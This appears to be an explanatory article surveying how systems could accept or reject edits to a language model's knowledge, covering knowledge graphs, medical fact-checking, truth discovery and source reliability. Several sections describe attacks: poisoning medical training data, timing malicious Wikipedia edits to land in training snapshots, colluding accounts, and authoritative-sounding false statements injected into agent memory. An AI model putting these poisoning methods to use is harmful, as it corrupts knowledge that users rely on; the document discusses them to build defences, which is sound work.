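Clemente and colleagues sum this up as accuracy on unrelated facts dropping below 60% after as few as 10 to 100 contradictions, which is true of many of the methods but not all. With 10 contradictions, the methods that learned at least 90% of them kept between 11% and 69% of the old facts. ROME and MEMIT kept more, but mainly because they learned so little. MEMIT had added thousands of facts to GPT-J in its developers' tests, so its score of zero here may reflect a poor fit with this small model or this set-up.

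It is harder to tell how much of the damage comes from the contradiction itself. The team directly compared contradictory facts with new, non-contradictory ones only in batches of 1,000, so the results don't show how many old facts the model would have lost after learning 10 non-contradictory facts. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model also needed twice as many passes through the data to learn contradictory statements, and the extra training could itself cause forgetting. But the team also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, with the same settings for both kinds of fact. The model then learned fewer of the contradictory statements and still lost much of its old knowledge, so extra training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

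The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. GPT-2 XL lost old facts even in runs where it failed to learn the contradictions, so an unsuccessful edit may do harm too. The scores cover only 2,000 facts, which are a smaller part of what these larger models know, so damage elsewhere would not show up. GPT-2 and GPT-J date from 2019 and 2021 and are small by current standards, and all the facts were short, simple statements. The results are a good reason to test for this damage before training a current model on contradictions, though it may not be as severe.

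The argument from damage also applies only to methods that change a model's weights. Adding "Lindqvist is the director" to LightEdit's external memory, for example, can't erase what the weights store about the capital of France. An operator who worries mainly about damage could switch to an external memory and accept as many contradictions as before.

### Why a contradiction is not a falsehood

The main objection to this view is that a true report of a new director contradicts what the model has learned just as a lie does, so even a perfect detector of contradictions would classify both the same way.

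Whether dissonance is any evidence of falsehood depends on how often true and false requests are dissonant. If D means that a request contradicts the model, Bayes' rule gives

P(false | D) / P(true | D) = [P(false) / P(true)] × [P(D | false) / P(D | true)].

A contradiction is evidence against a request only if false requests contradict the model more often than true ones do. Suppose that 10 out of 100 requests are false. Of the 90 true ones, 81 contradict the model, because people mostly write in to correct it. Of the 10 false ones, 6 contradict it, and the other 4 are inventions about matters on which it has no information, such as a prison sentence that Lindqvist never served. Only 6 of the 87 requests that contradict the model are then false, about 7%, compared with 10% of all requests. A system that refused all 87 would reject 81 true requests to stop 6 false ones, and would still accept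 the prison story. These numbers are hypothetical, and a service that attracts many pranksters might see the opposite pattern. An operator would have to measure the rates before treating contradiction as a warning sign.

Resistance makes more sense for facts that can't change, such as Okafor's birthplace, than for facts that can, such as who directs a museum. If a request contradicts the model about a birthplace, one of them must be wrong, and a model that has read the same birthplace in many documents is more likely to be right than a single anonymous message. A system could make birthplaces and founding dates hard to overturn while leaving directorships open, but this would still protect some errors. The model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia would have resisted "Windhoek", although the capital hadn't changed and the request was correct.

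### Checking or dating a claim instead of refusing it

Clemente and colleagues want to identify contradictory statements before a model trains on them, so that a person or a system can resolve the conflict first. They don't argue for refusing every contradiction. They expect contradictions to come from ordinary changes, such as new medical guidelines, and from misinformation campaigns.

They also suggest keeping both facts. When astronomers decided that Pluto was no longer a planet, people remembered both classifications and the reason for the change. Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed a formal version of this, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that treats each belief as a pair of a sentence and a time. The pairs (Okafor is the director, 2024) and (Lindqvist is the director, 2026) don't contradict each other, so a system can hold both. But a request to record Lindqvist as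 the director in 2024 conflicts with the stored pair for that year. The dates let the system distinguish a report of a change from a claim that its records were wrong all along.

A date doesn't make a claim true, since a liar can supply one too. Labelling the claim as a user's report would be accurate even if the user was lying, but the system would still have to choose a name or express uncertainty when someone asks who the director is now. It is also unclear whether dates would prevent the damage from training. Clemente and colleagues propose replacing edits with additions that keep the old fact and put it in context, but they didn't test whether a model treats a dated statement as an addition or as a contradiction.

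Using the detector to trigger a check avoids the worst result of refusal, because a true report of Lindqvist's appointment can still be accepted. It may not save much work, since 87 of every 100 requests in the invented example above would need checking. The story about prison would also go unchecked unless novel claims triggered a check too. The check must use a source other than the model's prior knowledge, such as the museum's website or a register of its officers, because the model's only answer is still "Okafor".

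## The view that a trusted knowledge base should decide

A knowledge base can provide an outside check on edit requests, which a model's own answers can't. The system accepts a request only if it agrees with the base. If the base is out of date, somebody has to correct it first. For example, when the Harbour Museum's board appoints Lindqvist to replace Okafor, a member of staff updates that one entry, and the system then accepts every later request that names Lindqvist.

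The main argument for this approach is that people can see why the system rejected a claim and can correct wrong entries. A program can also search a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples, for older facts that contradict a new one. This helps because editing methods often leave such contradictions in the model.

### How OneEdit combines a graph and a model

*OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that keeps a knowledge graph and a language model in agreement. Users type requests in ordinary language, and three components handle them.

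- The interpreter is a small language model that decides whether a message is a question or an edit request, and turns each request into a triple. The team trained it on everyday instructions and on edit requests that GPT-4 had modelled on ten handwritten ones.
- The controller looks the triple up in the graph and works out which earlier edits to undo, which new ones to make and which related facts to add.
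- The editor changes the graph and the model. It uses existing methods such as MEMIT, or GRACE, which stores edited internal states in a separate codebook and leaves the weights alone.

The controller looks for two kinds of conflict between edits. In a coverage conflict, two edits give the same subject and relation different objects. In a reverse conflict, the second edit changes the same fact stated in reverse, from object to subject. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, had earlier tested editing methods on both kinds, and on a third in which two edits conflict through a fact that links them.

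| Conflict | First edit | Second edit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (Harbour Museum, director, Okafor → Lindqvist) | (Harbour Museum, director, Lindqvist → Moreau) | Moreau directs the museum |
| Reverse | (Harbour Museum, director, Okafor → Lindqvist) | (Lindqvist, directs, Harbour Museum → Harbour Gallery) | Lindqvist no longer directs the museum |
| Composite | (Hamlet, written in, English → French) | (Shakespeare, wrote in, French → German) | Hamlet is in German, because Shakespeare wrote it |

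ROME and MEMIT handled coverage conflicts well on GPT-J, where the newest object was more likely than the previous one in over 99% of cases after two edits to the same fact. But both methods scored 0 on the implicit version of the reverse test. The second edit lowered the probability of the outdated fact by only 0.06% with ROME, and slightly raised it with MEMIT. A model edited to move Lindqvist to the gallery would therefore probably still name Lindqvist as the museum's director. Composite edits also damaged the linking fact, whose probability fell by 81% with ROME.

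Li and colleagues also tested whether a second edit can reverse a first. They chose subjects with several correct answers, such as a person who had attended several schools, then changed one answer and changed it back. In the harder half of the tests, ROME left more than half of the other correct answers less likely in 78% of cases, and MEMIT did so in 70%. An operator who accepts a false report about Lindqvist and then edits "Okafor" back in may therefore restore the right name but lose other facts. The team suggested using logical rules or a knowledge graph to detect conflicts, and several of its members later built OneEdit.

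### One request, step by step

Suppose OneEdit's graph contains (Harbour Museum, director, Okafor), and a user writes that Lindqvist is now the director of the Harbour Museum.

1. The interpreter produces the triple (Harbour Museum, director, Lindqvist).
2. The controller searches the graph for triples with the same subject and relation. If it found the identical triple, it would leave the model alone. If it found none, it would add the new triple and edit the model. Here it finds Okafor, so it undoes any earlier edit that put Okafor into the model, deletes the old triple, adds the new one and edits the model to match.
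3. Because "director" has a reverse relation, the controller also builds (Lindqvist, directs, Harbour Museum) and checks it for conflicts. If the graph lists Lindqvist as directing the Harbour Gallery, that triple counts as a conflict and the new one replaces it.
4. The controller collects related facts from the surrounding graph, derives others with logical rules, and has the editor write them into the model too. Without this step, a model edited to name a new US president may go on naming the previous president's wife as First Lady.

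The published procedure treats any different object as a conflict. This works for a post that one person holds at a time, but not for relations that can have several correct answers. If the graph lists Okafor as a member of the museum's board, a correct request to add Moreau would delete Okafor's membership.

The editor saves the change that each edit makes, so that it can subtract the change later. In symbols,

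M′ = M + Σθᵢ − Σθⱼ,

where M is the original model, the θᵢ are the saved changes from all edits so far, and the θⱼ are the changes to undo. Subtracting the latest change takes the model back to its earlier state, which Li's experiments showed a second edit often fails to do. It is less clear what happens when the operator removes an older edit, because the system calculated the later changes while that edit was in place. If the old answer came from the model's original training, there is no saved change to subtract, and the new edit simply goes on top.

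Saved changes are also useful when a fact changes back. A system that had replaced Jensen Huang with Colette Kress as Nvidia's chief executive could have subtracted that edit when Huang returned. Without saved changes, an operator would have to find the edit in the weights before removing it.

### What the tests with several users measured

Zhang and colleagues built two small graphs from Wikidata, one about American politicians and one about academics, and checked the entries by hand. To simulate several users, they edited each fact two or three times in a row, with a different object each time. The table gives results for GPT-J with three simulated users. The three middle columns show kinds of portability, and the average covers all five scores.

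| Method | Reliability | Locality | Reverse question | One-step inference | Replaced subject | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.987 | 0.328 | 0.544 | 0.380 | 0.523 | 0.552 |
| OneEdit with MEMIT | 0.832 | 0.983 | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.852 | 0.844 |
| GRACE | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.399 |
| OneEdit with GRACE | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.802 | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.886 |

OneEdit's best average was 0.886, compared with 0.552 for MEMIT, but part of that difference comes from using GRACE. Adding OneEdit raised the average from 0.552 to 0.844 with MEMIT and from 0.399 to 0.886 with GRACE. With two users, OneEdit's averages were 0.844 and 0.862, compared with 0.500 for MEMIT alone. The results were similar on Qwen2-7B, a newer model of about the same size.

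The rise in MEMIT's locality from 0.328 to 0.983 is good evidence for rollback, since undoing each edit before making the next left unrelated answers almost unchanged. The portability scores are harder to interpret because they depend on whether the graph contained the relevant facts. GRACE alone got none of the portability questions right, while OneEdit got most of them right because it had written related facts into the model as separate edits. Zhang and colleagues report that performance drops when the graph lacks those facts. OneEdit also made the requested edit less reliably than MEMIT or GRACE did alone.

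### Why the graph doesn't make the edits true

OneEdit's controller uses the graph to find any existing triple that the requested one contradicts, and then removes it. It doesn't compare how likely the two triples are to be true, so it accepts the newest claim, as AGM's success postulate requires.

The team created each test edit by taking a correct triple and replacing its object with a false one. The graph therefore originally contained the information needed to reject the false requests, and the procedure deletes it.

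The paper's abstract presents the controller as a way to "prevent toxic knowledge attacks", and the paper explains that an operator can identify malicious edits and roll them back. However, it gives no method for identifying them, and the experiments didn't include an attack. The paper describes the system's security as rudimentary and leaves protection against misuse to future work. OneEdit's contribution is to keep edits consistent and reversible, which limits the damage from a false edit once someone has found it by other means.

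Later systems make similar choices. *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) keeps each case's edits in a separate layer above an unchanged base graph, but within that layer the current edit always takes precedence. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) proposes a different editing method and recommends that anyone deploying such a system add verification.

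An operator who wanted the graph to take precedence could change one branch of OneEdit's procedure so that requests conflicting with the graph were held for checking. The system would then keep "Okafor" until someone confirmed Lindqvist's appointment.

### Checking claims against medical knowledge

Some medical systems use a knowledge graph to test claims. Alber, Yang and colleagues built one for *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding false medical articles written by AI. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann leads the team, corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to significantly increase the risk of medical harm. Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. The review *Challenges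 of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers.

The team's defence compares the medical relationships in a model's answer with those in a biomedical knowledge graph. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The review also reports an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Together these figures imply that about one in five flagged passages was harmless. That share would be higher in a service where harmful passages were rarer than in the test.

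This screen checks a model's outputs, so the false articles still affect the weights. But an operator could use it as an acceptance rule by running the same comparison on each edit request before changing the model.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, describe a similar checker, FAITH, in more detail. It works in four steps:

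1. GPT-4o breaks an answer into triples, such as (dry cough, symptom of, bronchiectasis).
2. FAITH matches the subject and object to entries in UMLS, a medical knowledge base with 3.4 million concepts and over 23 million relationships. If it can't match them, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score.
3. It finds the shortest path through the graph between the two entries.
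4. It scores the claim between −1 and 1, according to how well the path supports it.

A central part of the score is the average similarity in meaning between the claim's relation r̂ and the m relations along the path:

S = (1/m) Σ cos(rᵢ, r̂).

Here cos measures how similar the numerical representations of the two relations are. This helps distinguish a drug that treats a disease from one that patients with the disease must avoid, since the graph may connect drug and disease directly in both cases. FAITH then lowers the score for long paths and paths through very general concepts, which connect almost everything.

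Twenty UK clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions, and FAITH's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.70, higher than any other automatic measure tested. When the clinicians picked out the worst claim in a flawed answer, it was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 84% of the time. The scores would help a reviewer decide which claims to check, but they are too imprecise to settle a single edit request. A path in the graph also shows only that two things are related. If a graph records that Lindqvist runs exhibitions at the Harbour Museum, the false claim that Lindqvist directs the museum might still score fairly well.

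### Holding conflicts for a person to review

Software developers often propose a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before merging. In *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, Martin and Van Durme (2026) apply this process to documents. A language model breaks new sources into claims and compares each with the existing document. It drops claims that the document already covers, assigns new and relevant ones to a section, and flags contradictions. A reviewer can then approve or reject each proposed claim and see how the text would change.

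One experiment merged information from other language editions of Wikipedia into English articles. The method added 89% of the new claims, compared with 72% when a model rewrote the articles directly from the sources. Another experiment updated reports using sources that partly contradicted them. About 81% of the claims in the resulting reports were faithful to the sources, compared with 67% for direct rewriting.

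These experiments had no human reviewer, so the system left out every claim it flagged as a conflict. Martin and Van Durme explain that resolving a conflict means deciding which source to believe, and call this an open problem. Their precision measure has a similar limit, because it counts a falsehood copied accurately from a source as correct.

The procedure would hold back a report that Lindqvist had replaced Okafor, because it contradicts the document. But the invented story about Lindqvist's prison sentence doesn't contradict the document, so the automatic version would add it if it was relevant to the article.

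*Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes a review queue for facts extracted from factory maintenance records. Each fact has a status (proposed, verified or rejected), a confidence score and the text it came from. Technicians see the least certain facts first. AI agents can query the knowledge graph, but they can write to it only by submitting proposals. A museum could use the same arrangement, letting the public submit a claim that it has a new director while its staff decide whether the claim enters the verified list.

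The tests used 400 synthetic work orders, and Raj warns that real records would be harder. The queue's effect on accuracy is also unknown, because no study has looked at whether technicians would keep up with it. Raj calls the possibility of their falling behind the main operational risk. Reviewers can shorten the queue by approving facts in bulk above a chosen confidence level, but a threshold set too low would let errors through as "verified".

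Some knowledge bases can test a proposed change by running it. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Kintsugi*, keep a robot's task knowledge as explicit rules, and a language model proposes changes after watching failures. If M is the success rate on a set of tasks, K the current rules and K′ the proposed ones, the basic condition for accepting a change is

M_focus(K′) > M_focus(K) and M_protect(K′) ≥ M_protect(K).

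A change passes if the robot does better on the tasks that prompted it and no worse on a protected set. It can also pass if the success rate on the tasks that prompted it stays the same but another measure chosen in advance, such as the number of invalid actions, improves. No comparable experiment can establish who directs the Harbour Museum, so a knowledge base of such facts depends on documents and the people who check them.

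### Missing, late and misread facts

No knowledge base covers everything, so an acceptance rule needs a policy for claims that are missing from the base. A system that accepts them lets in the story about prison, while one that rejects them can't learn anything the base's editors haven't already added. Rejecting them makes sense for a complete list, such as a museum's own staff register, where a missing name means that the person doesn't work there, but it makes much less sense for an encyclopedia. Martin and Van Durme wrote questions from facts in other language editions of Wikipedia, and models given the original English articles answered only 30% of them. Merging in the other editions' claims raised this to 69%.

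Labelling a claim "unverifiable", as FAITH does, is more honest than automatically accepting or rejecting it, but the system still has to handle the claim. An operator could postpone the decision or store the claim as an unconfirmed report. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining several graphs to reduce gaps. This would probably help most with well-documented subjects and least with a small museum that appears in none of the graphs.

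A base also lags behind events. If Lindqvist takes over on Monday and an editor doesn't update the base until Friday, the system will reject true requests in the meantime. The delay is longer for systems that use a periodic copy of a base. In 2023, English Wikipedia produced full copies on the 1st and 20th of each month. A system relying on that schedule in 2026 would not have picked up Huang's return to Nvidia on November 23 until the next copy in December. The operator can shorten the delay by consulting the live base or by letting an official notice trigger an urgent review, but both leave less time to catch mistakes.

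The system can also misread a request before it reaches the base. OneEdit's interpreter might turn "Lindqvist, director of exhibitions" into (Harbour Museum, director, Lindqvist), and the controller would then check the wrong claim, even if it worked correctly. *GraphMERT* (2025), a study of ways to build medical knowledge graphs, found that a language model misinterpreted UMLS relations and systematically reversed some of them, even when the prompt included several examples. In Raj's tests, a language model working alone identified the type of failure in 55% of work orders, compared with 89% for handwritten rules. When an early version let the model override the rules, the model wrongly removed 99 failures from the records.

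Other results are much better. *MEDAKA* (2025) used language models to build a graph of drug information. A second language model judged 96.9% of 3,549 sampled triples correct, and its ratings closely matched human ones. Accuracy probably depends on how clear the text is and how exactly the triple must fit a fixed list of relations. Even at 96.9%, a base of a million triples would contain about 31,000 that were wrong or only partly right. Raj's final design uses the model as a second reader. When its result differs from the rules' result, the fact keeps its original value but moves up the review queue. An interpreter could also show the sender its triple and ask for confirmation, which would catch misreadings but wouldn't stop a sender from lying.

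### Attacks on the knowledge base

A trusted knowledge base is an attractive target because one false entry can both block true edits and approve false ones. Public knowledge bases are especially exposed, and the same risk applies to AI-written encyclopedias that take corrections from readers, such as Grokipedia.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) examines how an attacker could get false text into the periodic copies of Wikipedia that many AI developers train on. Volunteers often reverse vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before the copying program reaches a page stays in that copy permanently.

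The attacker therefore needs to predict when the program will reach a particular page. It worked through articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, and Wikipedia published the starting time. If t₀ is the start of the current run and tᵢ the time it reaches article i, then

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

where "prev" marks the times from the previous run. These predictions were mostly right to within about half an hour. The team then examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. Allowing for edits made too early or too late, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles in a copy. For the 35 other language editions they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure 25.3%.

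The researchers estimated these figures from past records and didn't edit any pages. The estimates don't account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit, which would make an attack on 6.5% of Wikipedia very difficult. Changing only the Harbour Museum's article would take a single well-timed edit, and an attacker who failed could try again at the next copy. The schedule and defences may have changed since 2023.

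Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a single malicious edit, because editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, about a tenth of that period. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. A day's delay seems to matter little for facts like who directs a museum. However, neither defence works well for pages that few people watch, or against subtle changes that look correct to an editor.

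A smaller base with named editors would be harder to vandalise, but its operator would have to pay for staff and the base would cover less. It would still contain some errors, and these can do harm. FAITH's performance fell when Zhou and colleagues added 20% random false links to their medical graph. An editor can look up who added a wrong entry and restore the old version, and the next request will use the corrected entry, but any model that has already learned the false fact needs a separate correction.

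### Toxic content that a truth check misses

A truth check can't determine whether to accept a request that makes no factual claim. If someone submits "Okafor is a disgrace", an interpreter might produce the triple (Okafor, is, disgrace). OneEdit's controller would find no other triple with that subject and relation, so it would add this one to the graph and the model. A checker like FAITH would probably find no entry for "disgrace" and label the statement unverifiable, without identifying it as abuse.

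Converting requests into triples gives some protection against abuse. A message that insults Okafor while reporting Lindqvist's appointment can become (Harbour Museum, director, Lindqvist), without the insult. A fixed list of relations and permitted values also helps. In Plant Memory, for example, an engineer must approve any new term before it enters the vocabulary. But a list broad enough for general knowledge will include relations such as "nickname" or "known for", which an abusive sender can use.

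Some harmful requests contain true claims. Okafor's home address might match the knowledge base, and a shared model that gave it to anyone who asked could put Okafor in danger. The system therefore needs a separate rule about harm, based on what could happen if the model repeated the claim. The clinicians in Zhou's study rated factuality and potential harm separately for a similar reason. They ranked the official answers best on both and those from a small Llama model worst, so accuracy may be a fair guide to safety in ordinary medical advice, but it is not one for a home address.

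*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* treats checks against biomedical knowledge bases as one safeguard among several, and recommends layers of protection around high-risk content. The harm rule should apply to edit requests even when the knowledge base confirms the claim, because a person's correct address would pass the truth check but could still be harmful to add.

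## The view that the source of a claim should decide

On this view, a system should decide how much to believe an edit request based on who sent it and how often that sender has been right. Even when a true report, a mistake and a lie are worded identically, their senders are likely to have different track records. The approach can also be applied to claims that no knowledge base contains, such as the story about Lindqvist's prison sentence.

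### How much a report should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the answer if one knows the numbers. Let H be the hypothesis that the museum has replaced Okafor, and E a source's report that it has. Then

P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)].

The first fraction on the right is the odds of a change before the report. The second is the source's reliability, which is how many times more likely the source is to make the report if it is true than if it is false. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 99, and a source reports a change with probability 0.9 if it happened and 0.01 if it didn't. Its reliability is then 0.9/0.01, or 90.

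| What the system receives | Reliability | Odds of a change afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| A report from this source | 90 | 90 to 99 | 48% |
| A second, independent report of the same quality | 90 | 8,100 to 99 | 99% |
| A copy of an earlier report | 1 | No change | No change |
| A report from someone who would make it either way | 1 | No change | No change |

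A copy adds nothing because a person who repeats whatever the first source reports will do so whether or not Okafor has gone.

The starting odds matter as much as the source. Odds of 1 to 99 are about right if directors stay eight years on average and the question is whether Okafor left in the past month. But if the model's information is two years old, the chance that Okafor has left is about 22%, and one report from the same source raises it to 96%.

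An operator still needs a way to arrive at the reliability figure of 90. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates reliability from a source's record. In its formulas for yes-or-no questions, a source with c correct and w incorrect earlier reports has a reliability of (c + 1)/(w + 1). A source that has never made a mistake needs 89 correct reports to reach 90. A new source scores 1, so its first report changes nothing, which is harsh for a service whose users mostly write in only once.

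Two observations from one source are also weaker evidence than two from different sources, because the single source may be less reliable than its record suggests. If each source has made eight correct reports and one mistake, one observation from each of two sources multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 20.25, while two separate observations from one source multiply them by 15.

Huang and her co-authors trained two small language models to count observations instead of reports. After eight repetitions of the same evidence, conventionally trained models' answers had drifted by about one unit of log-odds, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 73%. The new training cut this drift by about 90%. However, the prompts stated which reports were repetitions, and the team treats identifying repetitions as a separate problem.

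### Estimating sources and facts together

Nobody has checked most claims, so an operator often can't tell which sources have been right. Truth discovery methods estimate the reliability of sources and the truth of claims at the same time. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes their shared principle that a source gains weight if its claims often appear true, and a claim appears true if sources with high weight support it. These methods usually start with equal weights, choose the best-supported answers, reweight the sources by how well their claims match those answers, and repeat until the results settle. TruthFinder, an early method (Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu, 2007), scores a website by the average confidence in the facts it states.

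The survey illustrates this with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians. Source 2 is right about all of them.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Abraham Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Mahatma Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| John Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
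| Barack Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Franklin Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

A majority vote gets Obama's birthplace wrong and ties on Gandhi's. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called CRH, which gives each source the weight ln(all sources' errors / its own errors), where an error is a claim that differs from the current answer. Suppose CRH starts from the majority's answers and breaks the tie over Gandhi in favour of Porbandar. The three sources then have four, one and two errors, so their weights are 0.56, 1.95 and 1.25. Hawaii's single source now outweighs the two that support Kenya, by 1.95 to 1.81.

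If the method breaks the tie in favor of Mumbai instead, it gives source 3 the highest weight. It then keeps Kenya and also changes Washington's birthplace to Maryland. When there are few sources, a method that relies only on their agreement can trust the wrong one because of a single early guess.

Starting from facts that people have already checked makes this less likely. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied truth discovery at Google to 2.8 billion triples that programs had extracted from the web. It assumes that a source with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A, and each of n false values with probability (1 − A)/n. The method repeatedly re-estimates A as the average probability that the source's facts are true. When the team set the starting values using Freebase, a public knowledge base, the average squared error of one version fell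 from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the test's answers, so the true improvement may be smaller.

The model also separates mistakes on a page from mistakes made by the programs that extract claims from it. In one example, five programs together extracted "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times as Obama's nationality, although four pages gave "USA" and only two gave "Kenya". The same separation would be useful for edit requests, since a sender shouldn't be trusted less because an interpreter turned "director of exhibitions" into "director".

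Dong and her co-authors checked 100 websites with high scores by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's popularity. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. An operator who judged reliability by popularity would therefore often trust the wrong sites.

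### Copies and colluding accounts

Truth discovery treats agreement as strong evidence because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. If two sources are each right 80% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, they agree on the truth in 64% of cases and on the same falsehood in 0.4%. But colluding accounts can agree on a falsehood every time. Suppose five of them and three honest visitors answer the same ten questions about a museum, and the five give the same false answer to each question. The false answers win every vote in the first round. The five accounts then get perfect scores and the honest visitors get zero, so later rounds produce the same result.

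Even without an overall majority, colluders can earn weight by submitting true facts that anyone could look up, then use that weight on claims about the Harbour Museum, which few other people write about. Fang and colleagues point out that most truth discovery methods assume errors are accidental. In their experiments, an attacker who controlled 10% of the people rating a set of texts could greatly distort the combined ratings. One of their defences divides the raters into groups and takes the median of the groups' averages, which limits the effect of a few extreme ratings. This defence wouldn't carry over directly to claims about who the museum's director is, because names have no median.

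Shared mistakes can reveal that sources are not independent. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, calculate the probability that one source copies another from the values they share. If copiers take 80% of their values from another source, then with the numbers above, each shared falsehood multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while each shared truth multiplies them by only 1.2. In their example, five sources state where five researchers work, and two of the sources copy a third. A simple vote gives the wrong workplace for three researchers. Discounting the copies corrects two of these errors, and giving more weight to accurate sources corrects the other.

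This test needs several shared claims and some idea of which ones are false. Five new accounts that each send one message about Lindqvist share only one claim, and the test is meant to help decide whether that claim is false. Copy detection is also hard to scale, and Knowledge-Based Trust left it out because the techniques available at the time couldn't handle billions of web sources.

Researchers have also applied truth discovery to language models that look up documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a method that turns each claim into a yes-or-no question and compares the answers different sources support. Here too, the sources' agreement is misleading if they copy one another.

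### Telling helpful users from trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied a simpler version of this problem for chatbots in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users. Half of the users were helpers who labelled every message correctly, and the rest were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main test. Each user supplied about ten messages.

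The team compared ways of removing bad labels. One removed any label that differed from the prediction of a model trained on other parts of the data. Another removed all the labels of any user whose labels differed from that model's predictions too often, and a combined method did both. The table gives the classifier's error rate after training. "Gaslight" trolls submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe.

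| Labels removed | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| All labels from suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 12% | 28% |
| Exactly the wrong ones, with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

Checking a user's other messages clearly helped against ordinary trolls, who tend to troll repeatedly. All three filters did more harm than good against gaslight trolls, who most closely resemble someone who submits only plausible lies. The filters also measure how much a user agrees with what the model learned from other people's labels, so an expert who knows something that nobody else has reported could look like a troll.

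Ju and colleagues got similar results on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta, where considering a user's other messages also made bad ones easier to find. The labels in these experiments were about safety rather than facts, and the classifier was tiny by current standards, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest. The reason for looking at a user's whole record still applies.

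### Weighing sources in an agent's memory

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested whether source reliability improves an agent's memory. Singh's system, Nous, keeps a probability for each possible value of a subject and relation. For example, it might give Okafor a 90% chance of being the museum's director and Lindqvist 10%. When a report of value x arrives with reliability r, Nous updates each value v by

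p′(v) ∝ L(v) p(v), where L(v) = r if v = x, and L(v) = (1 − r)/(|V| − 1) otherwise.

Here |V| is the number of possible values, and r is a score between 0 and 1 instead of a ratio. With two possible values, a report with r = 0.9 multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. One such report naming Lindqvist would put both candidates at 50%, and a second would put Lindqvist at 90%. Nous also logs the probabilities before and after each update and the text that caused it.

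Replacing the update with last-write-wins made no clear difference on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. The score for matching the correct wording fell from 36.8 to 36.3, while a more lenient score rose slightly. Singh's explanation is that the conversations rarely contain conflicting claims from sources of different quality.

Singh simulated sequences of conflicting reports. When every report had the same source score r, Nous scored 67.1 and last-write-wins scored 73.5. With equal source scores, the update can't distinguish a correction from noise, so repeated or recent values gain probability however doubtful they are. When r reflected each source's actual trustworthiness, Nous scored 100 and last-write-wins scored 74.3.

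A real system has to estimate r. Singh first had a language model estimate it from each statement's wording. The model gave confident statements 0.95 on average and hedged ones 0.23. In test conversations where confident speakers were usually right, Nous scored 100, compared with 67 for last-write-wins and 90 for a language model that read every statement. In conversations where the true statement was hedged and the false one confident, Nous scored 0 and last-write-wins scored 42.

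An attacker can create the second situation on purpose. Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative style, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", and the model gave them an average reliability of 0.96. Nous therefore needed a score that the writer of a message couldn't raise, and Singh set

r = min(provenance, content).

The provenance score, r, depends on the channel the message arrived through. Hedged wording can lower r, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's limit. Singh then simulated an attack on a belief that four trusted reports had established, sending false reports through a channel with a provenance score of 0.2. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

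| How the memory decides | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of reports | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
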